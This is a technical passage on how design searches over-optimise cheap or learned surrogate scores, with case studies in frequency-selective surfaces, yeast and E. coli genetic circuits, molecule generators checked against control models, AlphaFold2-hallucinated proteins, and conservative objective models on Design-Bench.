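Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) measured the failure directly in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*. They designed frequency-selective surfaces, which are sheets of repeated metal patterns that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each pattern is a grid of 18 × 18 pixels. A symmetry rule leaves 45 of these free, so there are about 35 trillion possible patterns. Simulating 10,000 random patterns took two months. A surrogate model trained on most of these predicted the response of held-out patterns with an average error of 0.02 to 0.03.

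The researchers searched for designs that matched a target response, either blocking a band of frequencies (band-stop) or passing one (band-pass). A run succeeded if the design's average deviation from the target, computed with the accurate solver, was below 0.1. They used particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate in a group moves towards the best design it has found so far and the best the whole group has found.

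| Search | Band-stop success | Band-pass success | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
| Surrogate only, without the shared best design | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Some solver calls, physics-based uncertainty | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
| Some solver calls, uncertainty from ten networks | 52% | 100% | 444 s |
| Accurate solver for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |

In the first row, the surrogate predicted a deviation below 0.05 for most of the final designs, yet at least 90% of the runs failed. One wrongly scored design could become the shared best and draw the whole group toward it. Letting each candidate follow only its own best design almost completely fixed the band-pass search, without any estimate of uncertainty. Patterns close to the band-pass target are common among random designs, so candidates could find them near the training data. Good band-stop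 patterns are rare, and searches for them still did much worse with the surrogate than with the solver.

The physics-based estimate relies on a law that every correct prediction must obey. If T is the transmitted wave and R the reflected one, both complex numbers, then 1 + R = T. The estimate is the size of the violation:

uncertainty = |Re(T) − Re(R) − 1| + |Im(T) − Im(R)|.

If the surrogate predicts T = 0.3 and R = −0.6, for example, the violation is 0.1. On held-out designs, the rank correlation between the violation and the surrogate's actual error was 0.53 to 0.75. The disagreement among ten separately trained networks correlated with the error about as well, but computing the violation requires only one network. A prediction can still be wrong when it obeys the law. If the true values are T = 0.1 and R = −0.9, a surrogate that predicts T = 0.9 and R = −0.1 has a violation of zero.

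The guarded search calls the solver once per iteration. After a first stage of ten iterations, it always sends the candidate with the best predicted score, and the candidates then move towards the solver's results. If two iterations pass without improvement, they move towards designs with high uncertainty instead. The uncertainty determines where the search explores, not when it calls the solver. Xue and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used uncertainty to choose solver calls. Sending the most uncertain 10% of test designs to the solver cut the largest error by 50 to 60%, while sending a random 10% made almost no difference.

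The paper's headline success rate of over 50% comes from the ten networks, but its lead over the physics-based 45% could be chance. Both beat the 28% from the surrogate alone but use more computing time. Two independent surrogate-only runs without the shared best design would succeed at least once about 48% of the time (1 − 0.72²). Judging by the published runtimes, those two runs and the solver checks on their designs would take about as long as one run with physics-based uncertainty, so the method may do no better on the band-stop task than restarting the search.

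## Genetic circuits chosen by a cheap simulator

Nobody can simulate all 35 trillion patterns for a microwave surface, so its designers can't tell how far a search fell short of the best one. Engineers can calculate this shortfall exactly for small genetic circuits, because they assemble them from libraries of 6 to 20 measured parts. Flynn listed 21,362 such designs, scored them with a simulator that needs little computation and with more detailed ones, and calculated the regret from relying on the simpler simulator's scores.

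### Choosing a repressor for each gate

A genetic circuit is a group of genes that makes a cell respond to a combination of chemicals, for example by glowing when one is present and another is absent. *Genetic circuit design automation for yeast* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes circuits built from NOR gates in baker's yeast. In a NOR gate, two input promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene) control the gene for a repressor protein, which switches off an output promoter. The output is on only when both inputs are off. Engineers can build any logical function by connecting enough NOR gates.

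A wiring diagram shows which gate feeds which, but the engineer still has to assign a repressor to each gate. Repressors differ in how much input they need and in how completely they switch off their promoter. Engineers measure each one and fit a curve,

y = y_min + (y_max − y_min) · Kⁿ / (Kⁿ + xⁿ),

where x is the input, y is the output, K is the input at which the output has dropped halfway, and n sets how sharply it drops. Suppose one gate's output is 3 units when on and 0.3 when off. A following gate with K = 1 will switch between those two inputs. A gate with K = 10 will stay on for both, and the circuit will fail although its wiring is correct.

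CIDARLAB's design program *Cello* searches for the assignment with the largest predicted gap between on and off outputs. For small circuits, it can check every assignment. For larger ones, it can use simulated annealing, a random search method also used to place blocks on chips.

Cello's predictions have a good record. *Genetic circuit design automation* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 45 of 60 circuits designed for the bacterium *E. coli* gave the right output for every combination of inputs. Chen and colleagues built six yeast circuits, and five worked as predicted. The sixth failed for one combination of inputs because one gate's output varied between cells and was close to the next gate's switching point. A simulator that models only the average cell would not predict that failure.

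### Five levels of simulation

Flynn scores each design at five levels, using published measurements of single gates.

| Level | What it predicts | Computing time relative to L1 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Whether the wiring computes the right function | 0.4 |
| L1 | The gap between on and off outputs in an average cell | 1 |
| L2 | The same gap, allowing for differences between cells | 67 |
| L3 | How fast the cells grow while carrying the circuit | 2.2 |
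| L4 | How quickly the output responds | About 500, from a separate timing test |

L1 is the low-compute simulator in the main comparison. Its score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the lowest "on" output to the highest "off" output. For example, outputs of 2 and 0.02 give a score of 2.

L2 works with the whole spread of outputs across a population of cells. Its quality score is

(μ_on − μ_off) − (σ_on + σ_off),

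where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation of the outputs on a logarithmic scale. A second L2 score, for separation, divides the gap by the typical spread instead of subtracting it.

L3 multiplies the gates' effects on growth for each combination of inputs and uses the worst result as the score. Three gates that each slow growth by 10% give a score of 0.9³, or about 0.73. L1 does not include growth.

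L0 gives every assignment with the right wiring the same score, so it can't rank them. *GenCircuit-RL* (2026), Flynn's earlier system for training language models to design circuits, rewards valid code, valid structure and correct function. Its wiring check has the same limitation, so choosing between valid assignments requires a simulator.

### The exact regret

The regret formula from the helmet example applies here unchanged, but the references use different units. Flynn therefore divides the regret by the range of reference scores:

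R = (s_max − s_ref(d_cheap)) / (s_max − s_min).

R = 0 means that the design chosen using the simulator is the best on the list, and R = 1 means that it is the worst. Suppose the best circuit lets cells grow at 95% of their normal rate, the worst at 40% and the chosen one at 62%. Then R = (0.95 − 0.62)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.6.

Five gate libraries, four wiring diagrams and four reference scores would give 80 comparisons, but one library, for a gut bacterium, has no single-cell measurements, which leaves 72. The mean regret over these is 0.369. Regret is at least 0.5 in 25 comparisons and exactly zero in only six.

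The loss depends heavily on the reference. The low-compute simulator's pick typically beats about 93% of the designs when the reference is signal quality, but 55% when it is growth, which is barely better than a random choice. In the yeast library, the mean regret is 0.113 for signal quality and 0.801 for growth.

The simulator favours gates with strong signals, and some of those gates slow the cells down. Yeast is the worst case, but this can't be seen from the rank correlation between L1 and growth, which is +0.26 in the yeast library and slightly negative in the other four libraries.

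The 0-to-1 scale can also make a small loss look large. In one comparison for the gut bacterium, the regret in response time is 0.870, but the chosen circuit responds only about 22% more slowly than the fastest one.

Practising engineers already have some protection against slow growth. Cello predicts a circuit's effect on growth from measurements of each gate (Shin and colleagues, *Programming Escherichia coli to function as a digital display*, 2020). For yeast, Chen and colleagues set growth cut-offs of 0.7 for a gate and 0.5 for a whole circuit. Flynn's yeast result therefore shows how much is lost when growth is left out, and Cello's users may lose much less.

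Flynn also tested how much a filter on gates could help. The ideal filter that kept at least a quarter of the designs cut mean growth regret in yeast from 0.801 to 0.066, but finding it requires reference scores for every design. Simpler filters based on features of the simulator used to choose the circuits only reduced regret to between 0.655 and 0.741.

Simulating growth also takes little compute. At Flynn's timings, scoring all 21,362 designs for growth would take about 44 seconds. An engineer could also use growth to choose between designs that the cheap simulator scores almost equally. In one *E. coli* comparison, designs whose L1 scores differed by less than 0.001 had growth regrets that differed by up to 0.697.

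### The same designs judged by two references

These figures are for the design that the cheap simulator ranks first, which a real search may not find. Flynn therefore had language models propose circuits, without retraining the models, and kept the proposals that scored best on that simulator. One experiment used one set of proposals for a single yeast wiring diagram and judged the chosen designs against two references.

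| Reference | Least search | | | | Most search | Regret of the cheap simulator's top design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.623 | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.771 |
| Signal separation | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.248 | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0 |

More search brought the chosen designs closer to the one the simulator scored highest. That design is the best for signal separation but poor for growth, so regret fell when measured by signal separation and rose when measured by growth. The proposals and choices were identical under both measures, so the rise comes from the mismatch between the simulator's score and growth, not from a general harmful effect of searching. Measured by growth, this is over-optimisation, but an engineer who checked only signal separation would have seen steady improvement.

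Flynn also says that the control separates the effect of a more faithful model from the effect of a different objective. That is hard to accept, because the designs got worse on a reference that measures something the low-compute simulator was not built to predict. A cleaner test would compare two simulators of growth.

Across the wider circuit set, regret rose from 0.602 to 0.742 over five rounds in which the models saw their simulator scores and revised their designs. It also rose, from 0.605 to 0.711, in an evolutionary search that returned the scores. Regret did not rise similarly with best-of-n selection, which samples n designs and keeps the one with the best simulator score. It fell from 0.901 to 0.782 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and went from 0.880 to 0.885 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

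Flynn attributes the difference to feedback. In best-of-n selection the model never sees a score, so it can't steer later proposals towards designs the simulator scores highly. But best-of-n also started with much higher regret, and Opus was already close to the regret of the cheap simulator's top design, so regret had little room to rise. Each point represents only nine or ten runs, and the fall with Haiku could be chance. The result doesn't show that best-of-n selection is safe.

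In 44 paired comparisons at the highest search effort, Opus, the stronger searcher, got better scores than Haiku on the simulator used to choose designs, but its regret was 0.053 higher. The evidence for this difference is weak, since the 95% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.105.

Stopping a search before it reaches the cheap simulator's top design is not reliably safer either. Flynn ran two conventional search algorithms in 16 set-ups and judged the results by growth. In at least seven set-ups, the search returned designs that were on average no better for growth than that top design, and some were far worse.

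### Re-scoring the best designs

The simplest guard is to re-score the simulator's top-ranked designs with the reference and choose the best. Flynn's version uses 34% of the budget for this, so with a budget of 100 reference evaluations, the engineer re-scores the top 34 designs.

Flynn tested the rule on 360 combinations of library, wiring, reference and budget. The table gives the mean excess regret, which is the regret above the lowest achievable in each case.

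| Reference | Cheap simulator only | Re-scoring with 34% of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Signal separation | 0.189 | 0.002 |
| Growth | 0.447 | 0.014 |
| Response time | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| All | 0.305 | 0.016 |

Using the whole budget on the reference simulator gave 0.034. Re-scoring beat the cheap simulator alone in 330 of the 360 cases. It did better than the reference alone in 161 cases, tied in 37 and did worse in 162, so its lower average comes from avoiding large losses. More elaborate methods, which adjust the split between simulators during the search, did about as well as the best simple policies once the budget covered at least 128 reference evaluations.

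An engineer might prefer to measure how well the two simulators agree before deciding whether to re-score. This gave almost the same average regret, 0.017, but it can fail badly if the engineer measures agreement on one reference and relies on it for another. Measuring agreement on signal quality and then designing for growth led to regret of up to 0.355.

Re-scoring a fast simulator's top designs can't recover a good design that the simulator ranked too low. Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, give an example with 608 porous crystals for separating xenon and krypton. A fast estimate and a detailed simulation ranked the crystals almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Yet re-scoring the crystals that the fast estimate ranked highest left a regret of 4.52, compared with 0.41 for the best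 method with a learned correction. Only two of the 608 crystals came within 1% of the best, so small errors at the top of the ranking were enough to miss them.

In another task from the same paper, predicting how easily an electric field distorts a molecule, the low-fidelity and high-fidelity values were just as closely correlated. The regret from re-scoring was about 50 times smaller, though, because the two sources agreed on the best candidates. Re-scoring therefore depends more on agreement about the top candidates than on overall agreement.

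### Learned corrections

A learned correction is a model that predicts the reference score minus the cheap simulator's score. The search then maximises the cheap simulator's score plus this predicted difference. Flynn compared this with other guards on two libraries, giving every search a budget equivalent to two seconds of computing. Each figure below is the share of the avoidable regret that the search recovered, averaged over 40 runs. A value of 1 means the search found the best design, 0 means it found one as good as the cheap simulator's top choice, and a negative value means it found a worse one.

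| Score that the search maximised | Yeast, growth | Yeast, signal quality | *E. coli*, growth | *E. coli*, signal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator | 0.01 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 0.16 |
| Reference simulator | 0.94 | −2.17 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Cheap simulator with learned correction | 0.77 | Over budget | −0.48 | Over budget |
| Average of eight altered cheap simulators | 0.07 | −1.01 | −1.93 | 0.15 |
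| Worst cases of the eight | 0.15 | −3.50 | −1.98 | 0.06 |

The correction did very well on yeast growth and only slightly reduced the loss on *E. coli* growth. The growth simulator did better than the correction in both cases. It takes only about twice as long to run as the faster simulator, so there was little reason to approximate it.

A correction would be most useful for signal quality, because the detailed simulator takes 67 times as long. The two-second budget allows about 32 of its evaluations. In yeast that was too few for the search to move away from its starting designs, which explains the −2.17. But training the correction required 64 evaluations, more than the whole budget allows, and Flynn didn't try a smaller number.

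The correction for signal quality was also less accurate on the designs that searches returned. On randomly held-out designs, it explained between 52% and 97% of the variation in the difference, depending on the library. On the designs from searches, the median was 21%, compared with 74% for the growth correction, though those test sets contained only 4 to 31 designs each. When Flynn trained the yeast correction on designs in the lower 90% of the cheap simulator's scores and tested it on the top 10%, the typical error was 34% larger than with no correction.

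Lee and colleagues had more success with corrections in real searches over fixed lists of candidates. Their models train one neural network on plentiful, easily obtained data and a second on the difference between that data and the reference, and they retrain both as each new result arrives. The choice of model mattered a great deal. On the porous crystals, a Gaussian process, which is a standard statistical model, ended with a regret of 6.55, worse than simple re-scoring, but on a smooth test function with two variables it beat all the neural networks.

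### Risk-averse scores

To favour circuits that score well even if the cheap simulator is somewhat wrong, Flynn made eight versions of it with slightly different parameters and scored each circuit by its worst cases. This did worse than using the original simulator's score in three of the table's four columns (last row). In the fourth, yeast growth, it recovered 0.15 of the avoidable regret, far less than the 0.77 from a learned correction.

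The altered simulators disagree about the strength of signals, but every one of them leaves out growth. A circuit on which all eight agree can still slow the cells badly. The same weakness affects robot controllers trained on many simulators that share an error. Across 28 comparisons, the disagreement between the versions had a median rank correlation of only 0.09 with the real shortfall. (The conservative objective models that molecule designers use are cautious about unfamiliar designs instead.)

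Flynn also applied risk-averse scores to the full lists of designs, so an incomplete search couldn't affect the result. Of 608 selections, 61 were better than the ordinary choice, 137 were worse and 410 were unchanged.

Schladt and colleagues (2021), in *Automated design of robust genetic circuits*, report a better result from choosing circuits in the Cello library by a robustness score. Of 33 logic functions, 22 improved, by up to 26 times. Their work addresses differences between cells and uncertainty about parameters. This doesn't contradict Flynn's result, because choosing for robustness can help with variation that a model includes, while Flynn's result concerns losses that the low-compute simulator can't represent.

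Lee and colleagues got equally mixed results when they used uncertainty to decide which candidates to explore. On the porous crystals, using it raised one model's regret from 0.88 to 6.13. On two other chemistry tasks, one way of using uncertainty did better than ignoring it for all eleven of their neural-network models.

### Gate order and unbuilt circuits

Flynn chose the 34% figure using the same 360 cases that were then used to measure its success. Rules selected with one library left out at a time had a similar excess regret, 0.014, which suggests that such choices carry over between these libraries. But there are only five libraries, and nobody has tried the rule on any others.

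The list of 21,362 designs also includes each set of three or four gates in only one fixed order, although engineers can choose the order and the same gates can perform differently in different positions. Counting every order gives 432,372 designs. When Flynn recalculated eight comparisons with every order included, regret remained above zero in all of them, but mean regret fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

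The largest change was in the worst comparison, growth in a chain of three yeast gates, where regret fell from 0.9994 to 0.123. If the other yeast wirings stayed the same, that change alone would lower the library's mean growth regret from 0.801 to about 0.58. Regret rose in three of the eight comparisons, so the published figures are not consistently too high. They show that the cheap simulator often picks a poor design, but not how much an engineer who can also choose the order would lose.

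Some of the listed yeast circuits may be impossible to build. Flynn counts 12 gates in that library, but Chen and colleagues describe nine, each with a different repressor. Chen and colleagues also forbid using two gates with the same repressor in one circuit. If the extra gates are variants that share a repressor, the list includes combinations that Cello would reject.

The references also have faults. Only one of the five libraries includes measured response times, so 16 of the 20 comparisons on response time rely on default values. That library, for *E. coli*, has a misplaced decimal point in its published single-cell data. Correcting it in a separate test cut the unscaled regret in signal quality from 1.18 to 0.88 but did not change the cheap simulator's choice.

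Nobody built any of Flynn's circuits. The growth score assumes that each gate slows the cells independently, and an interaction between gates could change which circuit is best. Cello's record supports predictions of whether an output will be on or off, but ranking working circuits by quality or growth is a harder test. A laboratory could check directly, without many experiments, by building the cheap simulator's choice and the growth simulator's choice and comparing how the cells grow. Chen and colleagues measured growth this way in 40 states of their yeast circuits and found that it slowed in six.

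## Molecules and proteins designed against learned predictors

Biochemists have made and tested hundreds of proteins that they designed with learned predictors, whereas nobody built the genetic circuits in Flynn's study. Drug designers also use learned predictors to search for small molecules, but the best-known test of their methods only compares one predictor with another.

### Scoring molecules with control models

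In goal-directed generation, one program, the generator, proposes molecules and another scores them. The scoring program is often a surrogate, a model trained on laboratory results to predict, for example, how likely a molecule is to act on a protein involved in a disease. The generator keeps the highest-scoring molecules, modifies them and repeats the process. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, warns that generators can exploit spurious patterns in the scoring program.

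Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for such exploits with control models. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the test and repeat it. For each of three target proteins (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2), the researchers split a public set of measurements at random into two halves and train three predictors:

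- The optimisation model learns from the first half, and the generator maximises its score.
- The model control learns from the same half, with a different random seed.
- The data control learns from the second half.

Each predictor consists of 100 decision trees, and its score is the share of them that classify a molecule as active. The three predictors are about equally accurate, so chemists would normally treat them as interchangeable. If the generator finds molecules that really are active, all three scores should rise together.

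Renz and colleagues tested three generators: one that mutates and combines molecules, one that writes them as text, and one that searches a compressed numerical description of them. They compared the optimisation score with two control scores, one from a model retrained on the same data with a different random seed and one from a model trained on held-out data. The optimisation score ended well above both control scores, which sometimes fell during the search. They concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one model and its data, and they advised stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues point out that holding out data for the control takes a large part of it away from the optimisation model, which may not be feasible when data are scarce.

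### A gap that existed before the search

Langevin and colleagues measured how much the predictors disagree about molecules that no generator had produced. They set aside 10% of each dataset, added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates, and scored these molecules with all three predictors. Among those with the highest optimisation scores, the data control differed from the optimisation model by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For EGFR, the highest optimisation scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, while the data control scored the same molecules below 0.2. A generator could therefore produce molecules with a large gap between the two scores without finding any exploits.

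The datasets were small enough to explain this. The EGFR set has 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each half contains about 20 active molecules.

A fair comparison between selected and unselected designs therefore has to match generated molecules with held-out ones that have the same score, because any high score is likely to have been raised by an error in the predictor. Langevin and colleagues used the held-out molecules to calculate the range of control scores to expect at each stage of the search, and the generated molecules did not fall below it. The test is lenient, though, because it seems to compare the average of a run with a range meant to contain 95% of individual molecules. It also can't be applied to generated molecules that score higher than any held-out one. Langevin and colleagues accept that the generators may still be exploiting errors.

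They then built two tasks in which the predictors agreed from the start. For JAK2, they used 200 trees and required at least three training molecules at the end of every branch, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise single examples. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. They also started the generators from held-out molecules instead of a general chemical database. This time the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score throughout the search.

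On either explanation, the original molecules had inflated scores, but the remedies differ. Stopping early helps against exploits that appear late in a search, whereas a predictor that was poor from the start needs better data or a better model.

Agreement between the predictors did not produce good molecules. On both new tasks, the text-based generator proposed structures with features such as repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues call highly non-drug-like. Each predictor's input was a list of 1,024 bits recording which small fragments a molecule contains, and none of the predictors had learned whether a molecule is stable or possible to make.

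Scores based on physics have similar gaps. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports that a search that maximised only the docking score returned greasy, unreasonable molecules. The best molecules from three earlier generators scored only about 0.22 to 0.32 on a common measure of drug-likeness that runs from 0 to 1. To fix this, the researchers added synthesisability to the score, using a program that looks for a way to make each molecule.

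### How much a control can reveal

A control model reveals only the errors that it doesn't share with the optimised model. Suppose each predictor's score is the true value plus a shared error plus an error of its own, all normally distributed and independent. If s is the share of the error variance that the two predictors have in common, then

expected gap between the two scores = (1 − s) × expected inflation.

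In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and no exploits, the winner's score was about 4.6 and its true value about 2.3. If half the error variance is shared, the winner's control score is about 3.4, which reveals half the inflation. If 80% is shared, the control score is about 4.1, and a designer would probably take that as confirmation.

Langevin and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Among held-out molecules, the gap between the optimisation model and the data control grew as the optimisation score rose. The gap between the optimisation model and the model control, which was trained on the same half of the data, did not. Pairing similar molecules across the two halves, as they did for ALDH1, also makes the errors of models trained on different halves more alike. The predictors' agreement on ALDH1 could mean that they were right or that they were wrong in the same way, and only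 a laboratory test could tell which.

### Proteins that scored well and did not dissolve

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence and gives each prediction a confidence score. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) searched for sequences with high confidence scores to design rings of several identical protein chains.

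Their program starts with a random sequence and gives AlphaFold2 one copy for each chain in the intended ring. It scores the predicted structure by combining two measures of confidence with a measure of symmetry. It then changes the sequence, scores it again and usually keeps the change if the score improves. After a few hundred steps, AlphaFold2 predicts a symmetric ring with high confidence. Biochemists call this procedure hallucination.

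Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs that scored above 0.7 on both confidence measures and produced them in *E. coli*. Almost none dissolved in useful amounts. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the intended number of chains and a signal consistent with the predicted structure.

Wicky and colleagues then kept each predicted backbone, the path that a chain follows through space, and replaced the amino acids. They used ProteinMPNN, a network trained on known protein structures to propose a sequence for a given backbone, which is described in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022). They generated 24 to 48 sequences for each backbone and used AlphaFold2 to predict whether these would still form the ring. They tested 96 of the new designs.

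| Result in the laboratory | Redesigned proteins, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Bacteria produced large amounts of soluble protein | 71 (74%) |
| Size was consistent with the intended ring | 50 (52%) |
| A more precise measurement confirmed the number of chains | At least 21 (22%) |

The median yield of soluble protein rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of bacterial culture. Dauparas and colleagues report 73 soluble proteins instead of 71 for what appears to be the same experiment. Wicky and colleagues tried to crystallise 19 designs and obtained structures for seven. All seven had the right number of chains, and their backbones typically differed from the designs by 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

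The search had therefore found good shapes but bad sequences. Wicky and colleagues suggest that hundreds of optimisation steps against AlphaFold2 had overfitted the sequences, giving them high confidence scores but unrealistic physical properties. ProteinMPNN generates sequences without using AlphaFold2's score. AlphaFold2 is then used only to select among a few dozen of them, which leaves far less room to exploit its errors.

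A simpler explanation is that AlphaFold2's confidence doesn't measure solubility, so the search didn't select for soluble proteins. There is also some evidence of overfitting. A second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, confidently predicted the intended structure for almost all the redesigned sequences, but not for most of the original ones. If the original sequences had only been insoluble, both predictors would probably have predicted the same structure for them.

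The two batches aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers redesigned only some of the backbones and applied somewhat stricter filters to the second batch. But the same remedy has worked elsewhere. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, bacteria produced no readily detectable protein from a hallucinated sequence or from two sequences from the first round of redesign, but they produced six of eight proteins from later rounds.

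Dauparas and colleagues also improved designs made with Rosetta, an older program that uses a physical model to search for low-energy sequences. In one set of ring-shaped proteins, 40% of the Rosetta designs were soluble, and none was confirmed to have the intended number of chains. With ProteinMPNN, 88% were soluble and 27.7% had the intended number. For a set of cage-like proteins, however, the overall success rate was about the same as in an earlier study that used Rosetta. ProteinMPNN needed about a second per backbone, while people in the earlier study had spent more than a week correcting Rosetta's choices by hand.

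### A second predictor as a filter

RoseTTAFold2 would have been a useful filter for the original 150 designs, since it rejected most of them. It was much less informative about the redesigned sequences. It accepted almost all of them, but a quarter of the 96 proteins tested did not give large amounts of soluble protein, and nearly half were the wrong size. Both predictors were trained on known protein structures, which include few proteins that fail to dissolve.

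Newer methods build such filters into the search. BindCraft designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, for instance to block it. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, a 2026 paper on design software, BindCraft works as follows:

1. It searches for a binder by following the gradient of the version of AlphaFold2 made for groups of proteins. By default it uses all five trained models of that version, to avoid relying on the quirks of one.
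2. It redesigns the part of the binder that doesn't touch the target with SolubleMPNN, a relative of ProteinMPNN.
3. It checks the result with the single-protein version of AlphaFold2 and with PyRosetta, a physics-based program, and rejects designs that fail.

*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, cites the developers' reported success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. That is a large improvement over the first 150 hallucinated proteins, although attaching to a target is a different task from forming a symmetric ring.

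Outside users have had mixed results. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* (2025) used the program, without retraining or adjusting it, to design peptides, short chains of amino acids that it was not originally made for. The researchers confirmed strong binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5. The peptides for a third target, the pair of immune proteins PD-1 and PD-L1, came through the same procedure but showed no detectable binding.

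The two AlphaFold2 versions have similar architectures and were trained on many of the same structures, so the first check in step 3 is probably less independent than the physics-based one. A 2026 study of cancer therapies, *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, used both BindCraft and a pipeline in which RFdiffusion generated the backbones, ProteinMPNN chose the sequences, and AlphaFold2 only filtered the results. AlphaFold2 should be harder to exploit as a filter, because the search never follows its gradient, but selecting the highest-scoring designs still somewhat favours those whose scores are too high.

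None of these success rates shows how much the filters contributed. To measure that, a laboratory would also have to make a sample of the designs the filters rejected.

### Penalising what gradient ascent finds

Another guard changes the surrogate itself so that it gives low scores to the kind of design an optimiser would exploit. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed it for cases where the designer has a fixed set of past results and can't run new experiments during the search. Training repeats the first three steps below many times, and the search comes last:

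1. Take a design from the data and follow the surrogate's gradient for 50 steps, changing the design each time in the direction that most increases its predicted score.
2. Lower the surrogate's score for the design this produces.
3. Raise its scores for designs in the data by the same weight, so that it doesn't become pessimistic about everything, and fit it to their measured values as usual.
4. When training is finished, start from the best design in the data and follow the gradient for 50 steps to get the final design.

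If f(x) is the predicted score of design x and y its measured value, training minimises

½ · E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (E_ascent[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)]),

where E_data is an average over the data, E_ascent is an average over the designs from step 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary fitting error. Using the same number of gradient steps in training and in the final search keeps the search in the region where training has lowered the scores.

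A suitable α depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues normalise the scores and choose a limit τ on the difference in brackets. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average of 0.2 for the data and 1.5 for the designs from step 1. With τ at 0.5, the program raises α until the difference falls from 1.3 to 0.5.

The method penalises designs without checking whether they are really overrated. If they are as good as predicted, the surrogate will underrate them, and the search may return a worse design. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the average prediction for designs found in this way does not exceed their average true value. This limits average overestimation but not regret, which is how far the chosen design falls short of the best one. Like the risk-averse scores for genetic circuits, the method can't account for a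 requirement missing from the data, such as a molecule's stability.

### The benchmark and later doubts about it

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from the Design-Bench collection. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its result was the best true score among them, averaged over eight trials. The table gives the results of plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate.

| Task | Source of the "true" score | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent |
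|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | Random forest | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| Fluorescent protein | Neural network | 0.789 | 0.864 |
| Gene region that controls protein production | Neural network | 0.593 | 0.695 |
| DNA that binds a protein (TF Bind 8) | Table covering every sequence | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| Body of an ant-like robot | Robot simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| Body of a four-legged robot, D'Kitty | Robot simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 |
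| Controller for a hopping robot | Robot simulator | 1.0 | 1.035 |

On the two robot bodies, plain ascent produced a worse design than one the engineer already had. The conservative models were the only method that beat the best design in the data on all seven tasks. Their average normalised score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, which follows the gradient of an average of several ordinary surrogates. Their designs also kept their true scores better than those from plain ascent as the number of gradient steps grew.

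The advantage did not appear on every task. The conservative models scored the same as plain ascent on the fluorescent protein (0.864) and almost the same on the gene region (0.699). On TF Bind 8 they scored 0.945, slightly below plain ascent's 0.977, although the two methods' results overlap. The conservative models' largest reported gain was on the hopping robot, where they scored over 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method.

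*ExPT* (2023) left that task out because its scores were inconsistent with the values in the dataset, and *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) excluded it because of a bug in the benchmark's code. *ExPT* also dropped the superconductor task, since the random forest's scores correlated only weakly with the recorded values. *ROMO* (2023) compared the methods again in a modified set-up. On the hopping robot, plain ascent and conservative models performed about the same, with average scores of 288 and 285. On TF Bind 8, plain ascent averaged 0.647 and conservative models averaged 0.607.

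The two robot-body tasks are therefore the best remaining evidence for the method. They are also the tasks where plain ascent made the designs worse, so a conservative surrogate could help by preventing that damage.

The table shows another weakness: a learned model supplies the true score in three of the seven tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) explains that, in its version of the benchmark, this reference model is trained separately on the full dataset, while the search sees only part of it. For a molecule-design task, the reference is a random forest with a rank correlation of 0.792. The surrogate and the reference therefore learn from overlapping data and may share errors, like the optimisation model and the model control in the test by Renz and colleagues.

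### Testing the winners

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) propose a way to decide whether to trust a surrogate without relying on a second surrogate. The designer repeatedly draws a pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to pick the best one, and tests only that candidate experimentally. Ma and Zhao show that this needs far fewer experiments than checking the surrogate on random designs.

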